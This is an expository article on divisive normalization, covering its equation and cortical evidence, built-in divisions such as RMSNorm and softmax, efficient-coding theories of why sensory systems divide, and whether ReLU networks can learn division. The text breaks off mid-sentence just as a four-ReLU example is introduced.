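# Divisive normalization in trained neural networks: what they learn and why

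## What is divisive normalization, and what would it mean for a network to learn it?

Divisive normalization divides a neuron's response by a constant plus the pooled activity of a group of neurons. Neuroscientists proposed it around 1990 to explain how cells in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to receive visual signals) respond to patterns of different strength. They have since fitted much the same formula to recordings from the retina, the auditory cortex, the fruit fly's smell system and areas that represent the value of a choice. Many now regard it as a standard operation that the brain repeats across areas.

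Engineers build similar divisions into nearly every large artificial neural network, mostly because this makes training faster and more stable. Other networks contain no division, but training might still lead them to behave as if they did. Several theories hold that division is the best way for a sensory system to process natural inputs. If they are right, networks trained on such inputs should learn it too.

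### The equation

For a neuron, or a unit in a network, with index *i*, the standard form is

$$R_i = \frac{g\,D_i^{\,n}}{s^n + \sum_j w_{ij}\,D_j^{\,n}}$$

*R_i* is the response after normalization. *D_i* is the drive, the response that the unit's inputs would produce without division, and is usually a weighted sum of those inputs with negative values set to zero. The exponent *n* amplifies large drives relative to small ones, and in V1 it averages about 2. The gain *g* sets the maximum response. The constant *s* keeps the denominator above zero and determines how much drive a unit needs before its response begins to level off. The *D_j* are the drives of the units in the normalization pool, and each weight *w_ij* sets how strongly unit *j* suppresses unit *i*. A unit normally belongs to its own pool, as *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators*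 (Heeger, 1993) makes explicit, which is why its response can approach the maximum but never exceed it.

Some round numbers show how this works. Let *g* be 100 spikes per second, *n* = 2, *s* = 10, and every weight in the pool 1. A grating (a pattern of parallel light and dark bars) at the unit's preferred orientation gives it a drive of 20. With no other unit active, the response is 100 × 400 / (100 + 400) = 80 spikes per second. Now add a second grating that does nothing for this unit but gives another member of the pool a drive of 20. The numerator stays where it was and the denominator grows, so the response falls to 100 × 400 / (100 + 400 + 400), or about 44. The same calculation for weaker and stronger drives gives this:

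| Drive to the unit | Response alone | Response with the second grating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 17 |
| 20 | 80 | 44 |
| 40 | 94 | 76 |
| 80 | 98 | 93 |

The second grating reduces the unit's response by two thirds at the weakest drive and by almost nothing at the strongest. It adds 400 to *s*² in the denominator, which has the same effect as raising *s* from 10 to about 22. The response curve therefore shifts toward higher drives, but its maximum stays the same.

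### What it was meant to explain

Before the 1990s, the usual model of a V1 cell was linear. In this model, the cell adds up light and dark over its patch of the image with positive and negative weights, and fires in proportion to the sum. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, kept this linear stage and added mutual inhibition among the cells, which normalizes their responses with respect to contrast (the overall strength of variation in an image or patch, apart from its pattern). The new model accounted for considerably more recordings than the linear model did.

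The response of a V1 cell levels off as contrast rises, whereas a linear cell's response would keep rising in proportion. Laying a second grating over the preferred one at right angles reduces the cell's response, even though the second grating evokes no response alone. *Computational models of cortical visual processing* (Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon, 1996) reports that the response typically falls to about half. A pattern placed around the preferred stimulus also lowers the response (surround suppression), because the normalization pool covers a wider region of the image than the inputs that drive the cell. When several stimuli appear together, the response tends toward the average of the responses to each alone, well below their sum.

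Saturation alone is weak evidence for a pool, since every cell has a maximum firing rate. But a cell that saturated only because it reached that maximum would lose its preference for one stimulus over another at high contrast. Heeger and colleagues cite recordings in which the ratio between a cell's responses to its preferred and opposite directions of motion stays roughly constant as contrast rises, although both responses saturate. A shared denominator produces this pattern. With the constants above, two units in one pool with drives of 20 and 10 respond at 67 and 17. Doubling the contrast raises the drives to 40 and 20 but the responses only to 76 and 19, so both units are nearly saturated while the ratio is still 4 to 1.

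Averaging follows from the equation. Take *n* = 1, and suppose that two stimuli of equal contrast *c* would drive a unit by *ac* and *bc*, while each adds *c* to the pool. Alone, the stimuli evoke *gac*/(*s* + *c*) and *gbc*/(*s* + *c*), which approach *ga* and *gb* at high contrast. Together they evoke *g*(*a* + *b*)*c*/(*s* + 2*c*), which approaches *g*(*a* + *b*)/2. So a stimulus that excites the cell weakly on its own will reduce the cell's response to one that excites it more. If the contrasts differ, the higher-contrast stimulus gets most of the weight in the average. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009) observed this in populations of visual cortical neurons. Two superimposed gratings of similar contrast both contributed sizeably to the response, but when one had much more contrast than the other, it almost entirely determined the response. In *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*,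 Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023) found that the strength of normalization in awake mice varied from cell to cell about as much as it does in cats and macaques, so averaging is a tendency of the population from which individual cells depart.

The pool weights determine everything specific about a normalization model. Heeger's 1993 simulations used 240 model cells, covering four orientations, five spatial frequencies (coarse to fine bars), three kinds of motion preference and four phases. Cells shared a denominator if they differed only in preferred orientation, but not if they were tuned to different spatial frequencies. Heeger chose the filters so that their squared responses, summed over the pool, equal the stimulus energy in the band of frequencies the pool covers, whatever the stimulus pattern. A single drifting grating of contrast *c* has energy *c*². A flickering grating of contrast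 *c* has energy *c*²/2, because it is the sum of two gratings of contrast *c*/2 that drift in opposite directions. The two stimuli therefore produce different denominators, which let Heeger explain why linear predictions from one to the other had failed in recordings from direction-selective cells.

The normalization equation doesn't specify how a cell carries out the division. In the 1993 model, the suppression comes through feedback, which takes time to build up, so the model cells fire a burst when a stimulus first appears and then settle to the value that the equation gives. NYU's *V1 Computational Theory* lecture slides give an incomplete list of six candidate mechanisms, including inhibition that makes a cell's membrane leakier and synapses that weaken with use. The more recent *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* also treats normalization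 as a description of a computation that various mechanisms could implement, and builds it from recurrent amplification that is stronger for weak inputs than for strong ones. Similarly, an artificial network performs normalization if its responses obey the equation, even if no part of the network contains a division.

### Units, layers and training

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function in image networks is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, *x*), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Heeger's model cells apply the same rectification before squaring.

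A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, applies each of its filters, which are small sets of weights, at every position in the image. A filter for vertical edges, for example, detects them anywhere in the image. The units that share a filter form a channel. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it, and this region widens from layer to layer. Physiologists usually use the term more narrowly, for the region where a stimulus alone can make the cell fire. A surround that suppresses a network unit is therefore part of its receptive field in the engineer's sense but not in the physiologist's.

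Training sets the weights and biases, usually by gradient descent, which starts from random values. It measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, the loss. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, moves each weight a small step in that direction, and repeats the process. The loss usually depends only on the final output, such as whether a photograph is labeled correctly. Nobody specifies what the units in between should compute, so their behavior can be a finding.

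Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer is either an attention layer, which carries information between tokens by taking weighted averages over them, or a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. At the end, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

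### The divisions that engineers build in

Three operations in modern networks divide by a pool in nearly the sense of the equation. RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalization, takes a vector *x* with *d* entries and returns

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

where γ_i is a learned gain for each entry and ε is a very small constant. Square both sides and the normalization equation appears, with *n* = 2, *s*² = ε, every pool weight equal to 1/*d*, and γ_i² in the place of *g*. (Squaring hides the sign of *x_i*, which RMSNorm preserves.) The vector (3, 0, 0, 0), with gains of 1, has a root mean square of 1.5, so its first entry comes out as 2. Change the second entry from 0 to 4 and the root mean square is 2.5: the first entry now comes out as 1.2, although its own input has not moved. This is the overlaid grating again.

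LayerNorm (layer normalization), which is older, first subtracts the mean of the vector:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2$$

Here β_i is a learned shift, and the pool measures how far the entries spread around their mean. In a transformer, both operations work on one token's vector at a time.

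RMSNorm and LayerNorm remove the input's overall strength, rather than compressing it as the cortical model does, because their constant is much smaller. In V1, the constant *s* is comparable to ordinary drives, so responses still grow with contrast over a good part of the range. The ε in RMSNorm prevents division by zero and is negligible next to ordinary activity, so multiplying the whole input vector by ten hardly changes the output.

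Softmax, which turns a list of scores *z* into positive numbers that sum to 1, divides as well:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax is the normalization equation with *D_i* = e^{z_i}, *n* = 1, *s* = 0, and all weights and the gain equal to 1. If the scores are 2 and 0, the higher one gets a probability of 0.88, and adding a third score of 2 lowers that to 0.47. Transformers use softmax at the output, where the pool is the whole vocabulary, and in every attention layer, where the pool is the tokens that a given token can attend to. Because *s* = 0, the attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful.

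Like LayerNorm, batch normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes both for one unit at a time across a batch of training examples (in a convolutional layer, for one channel across all positions and all images in the batch). The pool therefore consists of the same unit's responses to other images. At test time the network uses averages stored during training, so the operation becomes a fixed gain and shift for each unit, and activity elsewhere in the network cannot change the denominator. This helps in studying image classifiers, since many contain batch normalization and no other division in their convolutional layers. If such a trained classifier normalizes its responses to a test image, something other than the built-in division must be responsible.

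### Three ways in which a network can come to normalize

A designer can write the normalization equation into a layer and leave some of its parameters, especially the pool weights, to training. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* describes a small model of this kind, with one layer of filters followed by a division, fitted to the spikes of neurons in macaque V1 while the animals saw natural images. It predicted the responses better than models without the division, though not as well as the best deep convolutional networks, and the fitted pool was selective for orientation, unlike the pool in Heeger's simulations. This result is evidence about which units should contribute to each unit's divisor, but it can't show that training leads to division, because the division was built into the model before training. AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep networks popular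 in 2012, also divided each unit by the activity of neighboring channels, but its designers chose the constants and the width of the pool themselves instead of leaving them to training.

A network has learned normalization if its responses follow the normalization equation even though nothing in the relevant layers divides. A ReLU network can only add, scale by fixed weights, and cut off at zero, so its output is a piecewise linear function of its input, whereas a ratio is curved. With enough units, the network can still approximate a ratio as closely as desired over a limited range. One way to do this uses the fact that the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Early units approximate the logarithms of the drive and the pool with straight segments, a later unit subtracts the second from the first, and further units approximate the exponential of the result, again with straight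 segments. It is an empirical question whether gradient descent finds this solution, finds another, or only learns to subtract, which can look much like division over a narrow range of inputs.

The question rarely arises in that form for transformers, because LayerNorm or RMSNorm comes before almost every layer. In a transformer, we can look instead for learned use of the built-in normalization, where trained weights control the denominator of a division the designer supplied. In the small RMSNorm example, the 4 in the second entry shrank the first entry from 2 to 1.2. Although the RMSNorm formula doesn't require it, a network could learn to write such a number into the residual stream solely to shrink the other entries, and it could shrink them more for some inputs than for others.

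Therefore, only learned normalization and learned use of a built-in normalization can show what training produces, and both need a comparison with the same architecture before training. A network with random weights already has wide receptive fields, biases and, in a transformer, all of its normalization denominators. These alone may cause some suppression, and only the rest can be attributed to training.

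## Why should a sensory system divide?

Theorists answer this question by picking a goal for the sensory system, making assumptions about the signals that reach it, and working out which computation best serves the goal. If that computation includes division by pooled activity, they have an optimality account of normalization and a prediction about which units belong in the pool. Normalization has many uses, so it may well have more than one justification, and the accounts below start from different goals.

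The oldest goal is to remove redundancy. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that early sensory processing should make neurons' responses to natural stimuli as independent of one another as possible. A response that others already predict uses capacity but adds little information. Barlow's proposal is one version of the efficient coding hypothesis.

### One scale behind many responses

Suppose we apply two filters at every position in a photograph, one for vertical edges and one for diagonal edges a few pixels away. If we sort the positions into groups by the first filter's response, the second filter's average response is close to zero in every group, so the two filters are uncorrelated. But the spread of the second filter's responses is small where the first filter responds weakly and large where it responds strongly, whether the strong response is positive or negative. This is called a bow-tie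 dependence because a plot with one column per group is narrow in the middle and wide at both ends.

Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, found bow-tie dependencies between filter responses to a wide variety of natural images and sounds. The dependencies appeared even for filters that do not overlap and filters chosen to be as independent as possible, and no linear operation can eliminate them. White noise produced none, so they come from the signals, not the filters.

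Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999) explained the pattern with a Gaussian scale mixture, in which each filter response is a product:

$$x_i = z\,u_i$$

The *u_i* are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and *z* is a positive random number shared by all the filters in a neighborhood. The *u_i* describe the local pattern, while *z* describes its strength, which is roughly the local contrast. Suppose that *z* is 1 in half of all patches and 3 in the other half. If one filter's response is 0.5, the probability that *z* is 3 is 27 percent, and a second filter's response has a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the first filter's response is 4, *z* is almost certainly 3, and the standard deviation rises to 3.0. In both cases, the second filter's response is equally likely to be positive or negative.

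Knowing *z* would solve the problem, because *x_i*/*z* = *u_i* and the *u_i* are independent. The system has only the *x_i*, so it must estimate *z* from them. For a given *z*, each squared response averages *z*², because each *u_j*² averages 1. The mean of the squared responses across a neighborhood is therefore an estimate of *z*², and dividing by its square root approximately recovers the pattern:

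$$\hat u_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{s^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Here *N* is the number of filters. The constant *s*² reflects what the system can assume about contrast before it sees the patch, and it matters most when the responses are weak. In *Dependency Reduction with Divisive Normalization*, Lyu (2011) proves, for one common choice of the distribution of *z*, that both the most probable value of *z*² and its average, given the responses, equal a fixed factor times the sum of a constant and the squared responses. Squaring both sides of the formula gives the normalization equation with an exponent of 2.

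Two patches with the same pattern but a fivefold difference in contrast show the effect. The last two rows use *s* = 1.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern *u* | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Faint patch, *z* = 2 | 2.4 | −1.2 | 1.8 | −2.2 |
| Strong patch, *z* = 10 | 12 | −6 | 9 | −11 |
| Faint patch after division | 1.09 | −0.55 | 0.82 | −1.00 |
| Strong patch after division | 1.22 | −0.61 | 0.92 | −1.12 |

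Division reduces the difference between the responses to the two patches from a factor of five to about 12 percent. This example is lucky because the squares of these four *u* values happen to average 0.96. The average of four such squares has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so four filters generally give a poor estimate of *z*². With a hundred filters, the standard deviation falls to 0.14.

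*The Hamiltonian brain* (Aitchison and Lengyel, 2014) uses the same mixture for a different goal, inferring what the image contains. In its model of V1, the neurons represent plausible values of *u* given the image. A very strong image could mean that many features are unusually intense at once, but a single large *z* is the more probable explanation. The inferred features therefore stay moderate, which amounts to dividing out the contrast. The model also accounts for why V1 responses become less variable when a stimulus appears, an observation unrelated to redundancy. When the image is blank, *z* is probably near zero, so almost any value of *u* fits the image and the responses vary widely.

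### Pools fitted to images and sounds

If two filters nearly always share a scale, each is a good source for estimating the other's *z* and deserves a large weight in its pool. Schwartz and Simoncelli calculated such weights from natural signals. They modeled the variance of a filter's response *L_i*, given the responses of its neighbors, as

$$\operatorname{var}(L_i \mid \text{neighbors}) = \sigma^2 + \sum_j w_{ij}L_j^2$$

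They then chose the weights and the constant that made the actual responses most probable, assuming a Gaussian distribution with this variance, because maximizing the independence of the responses directly would have taken too much computation. The model's output is each squared response divided by its predicted variance.

For vision, they used ten standard test photographs and a center filter tuned to vertical edges. The filters in its pool covered four orientations, two spatial frequencies and a region three times the center filter's diameter. For hearing, they used nine recordings of speech and animal sounds, each about six seconds long. The center filter responded best to 2,000 Hz, and its pool covered sixteen frequencies from 205 to 4,768 Hz, at several delays. Then they froze the weights, gave the model the gratings and tones from published experiments, and compared its output with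 the recordings from those experiments.

The fitted pools differed from the equally weighted pools of earlier models. Edges in natural scenes tend to continue along smooth contours, so neighboring filters with the same orientation got larger weights than perpendicular ones. As a result, a surrounding grating suppressed the model's response more when it was parallel to the central grating, and a macaque V1 cell behaved the same way. In hearing, a masking tone at 1.25 times the preferred frequency had a larger effect than one at 2.08 times, both in the model and in a cat auditory nerve fiber.

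The model also reproduced a V1 cell whose preferred stimulus size shrank as contrast rose. At low contrast the constant dominates the denominator, so the pool hardly matters. As contrast rises the pool comes to dominate, and enlarging the grating soon adds more suppression than drive. The model's linear filter stays fixed and only the denominator changes, whereas physiologists had often taken such changes to mean that a cell's basic tuning depends on input strength.

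The agreement is qualitative. Schwartz and Simoncelli compared their model with typical cells, chose the constant to match each cell's sensitivity, and rescaled the model's maximum response to match the cell's. They also required the weights to be positive, so the model's surrounds could only suppress a response. Several experiments, however, had found surrounds that enhance one. But they did not fit the weights to neural data, and the weights determine which surrounds suppress most.

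### When the surround belongs to something else

Fixed weights imply that two neighboring filters share a scale to the same degree in every image. This fails at the edge of an object. Suppose the faint patch from the table lies inside a surround with the same pattern but the strong patch's contrast. Pooling the four center filters with four surround filters gives a mean square of about 50, and the first filter's normalized response drops to 0.34. The center filters alone would have given 1.09, which is closer to the true pattern value of 1.2.

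Coen-Cagli, Kohn and Schwartz (2015) addressed this with flexible normalization, in which the surround enters the pool only to the extent that it seems to share the center's scale. Their model has two explanations for every image. Either the center and the surround have one *z* in common, or each has its own. The filter responses determine the probability *p* of a common scale, and the predicted response is a weighted average:

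$$R = p\,R_{\text{shared}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{separate}}$$

The denominator of *R*_shared includes the surround, while the denominator of *R*_separate contains only the center. In a uniform texture, *p* is close to 1 and suppression is strong. When the surround has a different texture from the center, *p* falls and most of the suppression disappears.

In macaque V1, the strength of surround suppression varied considerably across natural images, and the inferred dependence between center and surround predicted this variation better than existing descriptions of surround suppression did. Flexible normalization is harder for a network than the standard equation because the weights in the denominator change with the image. Some part of the network has to determine whether center and surround are dependent before the surround can suppress the center.

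### How much redundancy does division remove?

Lyu put a number on the dependence that remains after division. The measure is multi-information, the sum of the entropies of the individual responses minus the entropy of all of them together. It is zero only if the responses are independent. For one kind of Gaussian scale mixture, the multivariate *t* distribution, Lyu derived exact formulas for the multi-information before and after division. They depend on the number of inputs and on a shape parameter, which was close to 1 in fits to natural images and sounds. With the parameter set to 1, the formulas give these values:

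| Inputs in the pool | Multi-information before division (bits) | After division (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 33.4 | 2.7 |

With four inputs or fewer, division makes the responses more dependent on each other. This is partly because so few filters give a poor estimate of *z*. Division also introduces a dependence because the squares of the normalized responses cannot sum to more than 1. If one of two responses is close to 1, the other must be close to 0. In a large pool, individual responses rarely come near this limit.

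Measurements on 20 nature photographs and 10 sound clips partly matched the formulas. Division again increased dependence for the smallest pools and reduced it for larger ones. But the reduction per input began to decline in large windows, where the formulas predicted it would keep rising. Lyu attributes this to distant filters depending on each other less than near ones, whereas every pair in the *t* distribution is equally dependent. The best pool for natural signals would then be large but local.

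Even for the *t* distribution, division only approximates the best transformation. Radial Gaussianization does better by rescaling the whole vector of responses so that its length is distributed like that of a Gaussian vector. The output of radial Gaussianization keeps growing with the input, whereas the output of division levels off. In *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images*, Sinz and Bethge (2013) used a slightly more general form of radial Gaussianization as the benchmark for division on natural image patches. They found that division with a fixed constant left a substantial part of the removable redundancy in place.

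Fixed division would be optimal for a much narrower distribution of patch contrasts than the real one. With real patches, it pushes the responses to many strong patches up to its ceiling and the responses to many weak ones down toward zero. If all responses ended up at one of these extremes, you could infer from a single response how strong the others were, and division was supposed to remove this dependence.

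Sinz and Bethge tried two remedies. The first, adding two parameters to the formula, removed much more redundancy, but the best-fitting response curve started above zero at the lowest contrasts and never leveled off, unlike the curves of cortical neurons. The second was to let the constant *s* change over time. They simulated an eye that jumps to a random place in an image and then drifts slightly, so that successive patches have similar contrast. Setting *s* from the immediately preceding responses brought the redundancy close to the minimum. Varying *s* without regard to recent contrast could not have achieved this.

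V1 neurons shift their response curves when the ambient contrast changes. *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization* (Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001) had already linked adaptation in cortical neurons to image statistics. Sinz and Bethge predict that the shift happens from one fixation to the next, which earlier measurements in anesthetized animals could not test. An image classifier receives one still picture at a time, so it could shift its response curves this way only by estimating the ambient contrast from other parts of the picture.

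### Inputs for which division is exactly right

Firing rates are limited, so the ceiling on the output need not be a defect. Lyu left open whether division would be optimal under this kind of biological constraint. Bucher and Brandenburger (2022), in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, found a constraint under which division can be optimal. They reversed the usual derivation, starting from the normalization equation and asking which inputs it encodes best.

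Division is one of many codes that keep a weighted sum of the firing rates below a fixed maximum. If noise is low and all firing rates require the same energy, the code among these that transmits the most information uses every permitted combination of rates equally often. For example, a single neuron that responds to an input *x* with *x*/(1 + *x*) meets this condition if the fraction of inputs smaller than *x* is also *x*/(1 + *x*). Three quarters of the inputs are then below 3, and an input of 3 evokes a response of 0.75. Each response equals the fraction of inputs smaller than the one that evoked it, so all responses between 0 and 1 are equally common.

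Inputs with this property follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large values are much more common than in a Gaussian. Bucher and Brandenburger prove that, for any number of neurons, division is efficient if and only if the inputs follow a particular multivariate Pareto distribution. Like the Gaussian scale mixture, this distribution has a shared random scale and produces a bow-tie. The theorem also requires that the exponent *n* in the normalization equation equal the shape parameter of the distribution, and that the weight of an input with typical size σ_j be (*s*/σ_j)^*n*, so inputs that are usually large get smaller weights.

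In an exploratory test, the Pareto distribution fitted pairs of filter responses to natural images better than the *t* distribution did, with an average log-likelihood per image of −5.19 million compared with −5.65 million. The average shape parameter was 1.2. Bucher and Brandenburger call this comparable to exponents from neural recordings, although it is well below the average of about 2 for V1 cells.

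The proof requires all neurons to share one denominator, so it doesn't cover pools that depend on distance or orientation, such as those Schwartz and Simoncelli derived from the images. Other codes can be as efficient as division for the same inputs. If high firing rates use more energy, the ideal input distribution changes, so a poor fit could mean either that the code is inefficient or that the assumed energy use is wrong. The theorem also doesn't establish full independence, because firing rates with a limited sum always constrain one another.

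### Division as part of a task

The accounts so far depend mainly on the signal, but the task can also give a system reason to divide. In many tasks, a nuisance variable affects the input but not the correct answer, as contrast does when the task is to judge orientation. Bucher and Brandenburger say that, beyond efficient coding, the benefits of normalization include tuning that is unaffected by such variables.

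Beck, Latham and Pouget (2011) studied nuisance variables in neurons that represent both an estimate and its uncertainty. Suppose a brain must work out where an object is relative to the head. This position is the sum of the object's position on the retina and the eye's position, and the brain is uncertain about both. For every possible sum, the brain must add up the probabilities of all the combinations that produce it, which is called marginalization.

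In the simplest version of their code, the total activity *K* of a population equals the precision of its estimate, which is one over the variance. A second weighted sum of the activity, *B*, equals *K* times the estimate. When two independent quantities are added, their variances add, so the output population needs

$$K_{\text{out}}=\frac{K_1K_2}{K_1+K_2},\qquad B_{\text{out}}=\frac{B_1K_2+B_2K_1}{K_1+K_2}$$

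Both expressions have products of activities in the numerator and the total activity of the two input populations in the denominator. If the eye position is 10 degrees with a precision of 4, and the retinal position is 5 degrees with a precision of 12, then *B*₁ is 40 and *B*₂ is 60. The output has a precision of 48/16 = 3 and a *B* of 720/16 = 45, so the estimate is 45/3 = 15 degrees, the sum of the two positions. A population that only added its inputs' spikes would have a precision of 16, which is too high because the sum of two uncertain quantities is less certain than either one.

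The argument assumes that the variability of firing grows in proportion to its average and that tuning curves keep their shape when activity rises or falls. Under these conditions, Beck and colleagues found that circuits with a squaring nonlinearity and divisive normalization perform nearly optimally on a range of marginalization tasks. The division is necessary only because reliability varies. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ were the same on every trial, the denominator would be constant, and fixed weights could replace it.

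Jaini and Burge (2017) looked for the filters that allow the most accurate estimates in particular visual tasks, such as estimating the speed of an image across the retina or the small differences between the two eyes' views. If the model first divides each natural patch by its contrast, the best filters' responses to patches moving at any given speed are close to Gaussian. The most accurate way to compare candidate speeds then needs only squares and products of the responses. Without the division, responses to patches that move at the same speed vary in scale with contrast, so they form a scale mixture with many extreme values.

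Jaini and Burge built this division in, so their result is evidence only that normalization makes a task easier. Iyer and Burge (2019) likewise treat normalization, the receptive field, and the noise as basic components of any model of responses to natural images.

### What the accounts predict for a trained network

These theorists were explaining neurons, so their accounts have to be adapted somewhat before they can apply to a trained network. For each account, the table gives the conditions under which we should expect a network to learn normalization, and the pool that should result.

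| Account | Training objective | Training data | Expected pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy reduction | Independent responses | Natural images or sounds, but not white noise | Many nearby units, with the largest weights for those with similar tuning |
| Flexible normalization | Inference of local features | Natural images with boundaries between textures | Center and surround in uniform regions, the center alone at boundaries |
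| Pareto coding | Maximum information with limited responses and little noise | Inputs with a shared scale and many extreme values | One pool for all units, with smaller weights for inputs that are usually large |
| Marginalization | Correct estimate and uncertainty after averaging over a nuisance variable | Inputs whose reliability changes from trial to trial | Total activity of the input populations |
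| Task-optimal filters | Accuracy on one particular judgment | Natural patches whose contrast is unrelated to the answer | Units that together measure the contrast of the patch |

Changing the training data would distinguish between some of these accounts. Equalizing local contrast across all training images would remove most of the shared scale, which is the main reason to divide in every row except marginalization. Varying the noise from image to image while holding contrast fixed would do the opposite.

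Image classifiers fit none of the rows exactly. They resemble the last row in that their labels rarely depend on contrast. But a classifier picks the category with the highest score, and if all scores rise together with contrast, the same category still scores highest. The classifier can therefore label low- and high-contrast images correctly without division.

### From optimal to learned

An optimality proof shows that one computation achieves a stated goal better than the alternatives. Gradient descent only lowers the loss it is given, and the usual loss for an image classifier has no term for redundancy. Training may still produce efficient codes, but this has to be tested by experiment, and the closest evidence concerns orientation and color, not division.

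*Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (Jeon, Choi and Kwon, 2025) reviews an experiment in which Benjamin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to reproduce its input. Efficient coding theory predicts that such a network should represent common orientations and hues more precisely than rare ones. The network did so during training, although the loss did not directly reward this. The difference had largely faded by the time training fully converged, because the network had learned to reproduce all values about equally well. Jeon and colleagues point to the lack of any bottleneck or other pressure to encode efficiently as an explanation.

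Their own network has a bottleneck that compresses 32-by-32-pixel images of striped patches into five-number codes. An additional training objective keeps the distribution of these codes close to a fixed shape. Horizontal and vertical stripes were the most common in the training data, and the trained network encoded them most precisely. The comparison is loose because the two networks differ in much more than the bottleneck, but it fits the idea that an efficient code lasts only where capacity is scarce.

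Training can also find a nonlinear efficient code, given a suitable objective. Lipshutz and Simoncelli (2024), in *Shaping the distribution of neural responses with interneurons*, built a model circuit that adjusts its connections and the response curves of its inhibitory neurons. Its objective is to give the responses a chosen distribution while changing the inputs as little as possible. The circuit received filter responses to natural images, with independent Gaussian responses as the target, and learned a transformation that greatly reduced the dependence between its neurons. Its inhibitory neurons subtract, and no equation in the circuit divides one neuron's activity by that of others. The learned responses may not obey the normalization equation, since the ideal transformation to a Gaussian departs from division at high contrast.

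The two kinds of account therefore predict different effects of longer training. If a network normalizes because its capacity is limited, the normalization should weaken as the network gets wider or as training approaches convergence. But in a marginalization task, the correct answer includes the division, so longer training should bring the network closer to that division.

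## How can one tell division from other kinds of suppression?

We need to establish that a network normalizes before asking why. Adding a second stimulus, called a mask, can lower a unit's response to its preferred stimulus. Division can cause this drop, but so can subtraction or saturation in an earlier layer. We can rule out some of these possibilities before any experiment, because ReLU networks cannot compute certain functions.

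### What a ReLU network can compute

Consider a network without biases. If we multiply its input by a positive number *k*, every weighted sum in the first layer grows by the same factor. The ReLU preserves the factor, since max(0, *kx*) = *k* max(0, *x*), and so does max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighboring responses. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the whole network satisfies

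$$f(kx)=k\,f(x)\qquad\text{for all } k>0$$

A bias-free ReLU network is positively homogeneous of degree 1, meaning that multiplying the image by a positive number *k* multiplies every unit's response by *k*. The normalized response without a constant is *D*²/(*D*² + *M*²), where *D* is the unit's drive and *M* is the drive that a mask adds to the pool. This ratio has degree 0, so it is the same at every scale, because multiplying the image by *k* multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by *k*². A bias-free ReLU network therefore cannot compute it, whatever the network's size or training. The network's responses also cannot level off with contrast as a V1 cell's do, because doubling the contrast doubles them.

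Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, used this property to improve denoising, the recovery of a clean photograph from a noisy one. They wrote the output of an ordinary ReLU network as

$$f(y)=A_y\,y+b_y$$

Here *y* is the noisy image, the matrix *A_y* combines the weights of the units active for that image, and the net bias *b_y* is the combined contribution of all the biases. The net bias was small at the noise levels used in training, but it grew sharply beyond them, and performance collapsed. Networks without biases kept working at higher noise levels. One trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 255) still denoised well at 90.

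*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) tested the scaling property in one trained denoiser. The output matched the prediction to within rounding error at nine scale factors. A single LayerNorm, which is of degree 0, raised the error to about 90 percent of the expected output.

A function of degree 1 can still perform a limited kind of gain control, because *A_y* depends on the image's pattern, though not on its scale. In the bias-free networks of Mohan and colleagues, for example, each output pixel was a weighted average of input pixels, and the average covered a wider area when the image was noisier. The gain can therefore depend on how strong one part of the input is relative to another, as in the degree-1 ratio *D*²/√(*D*² + *M*²). If *D* and *M* are both 20, the mask lowers the response from 20 to 14, and if both are 40, from 40 to 28. Bamberger, Heckel and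 Krahmer (2023), in *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, prove that bias-free ReLU networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function of degree 1, with an error below any chosen fraction of the input's length. One hidden layer is not enough. The proof doesn't bound the number of units needed or show whether gradient descent would find the right weights.

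Averaging two stimuli is also of degree 1, and it needs no ratio at all. Suppose earlier units measure the contrasts *A* and *B* of two stimuli, and a later unit computes

$$R = aA+bB-\frac{a+b}{2}\min(A,B),\qquad \min(A,B)=A-\max(0,\,A-B)$$

With *a* = 10, *b* = 2 and both contrasts equal to 3, the unit's response is 30 to one stimulus, 6 to the other and 18 to the pair, which is exactly the average. This holds whenever the two contrasts are equal. So a unit that averages may be using only fixed weights and one ReLU.

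Biases allow the response to bend as contrast rises. The divisive unit from the first worked example responds at 50, 80, 94 and 98 to drives of 10, 20, 40 and 80. Four ReLUs reproduce all four values:

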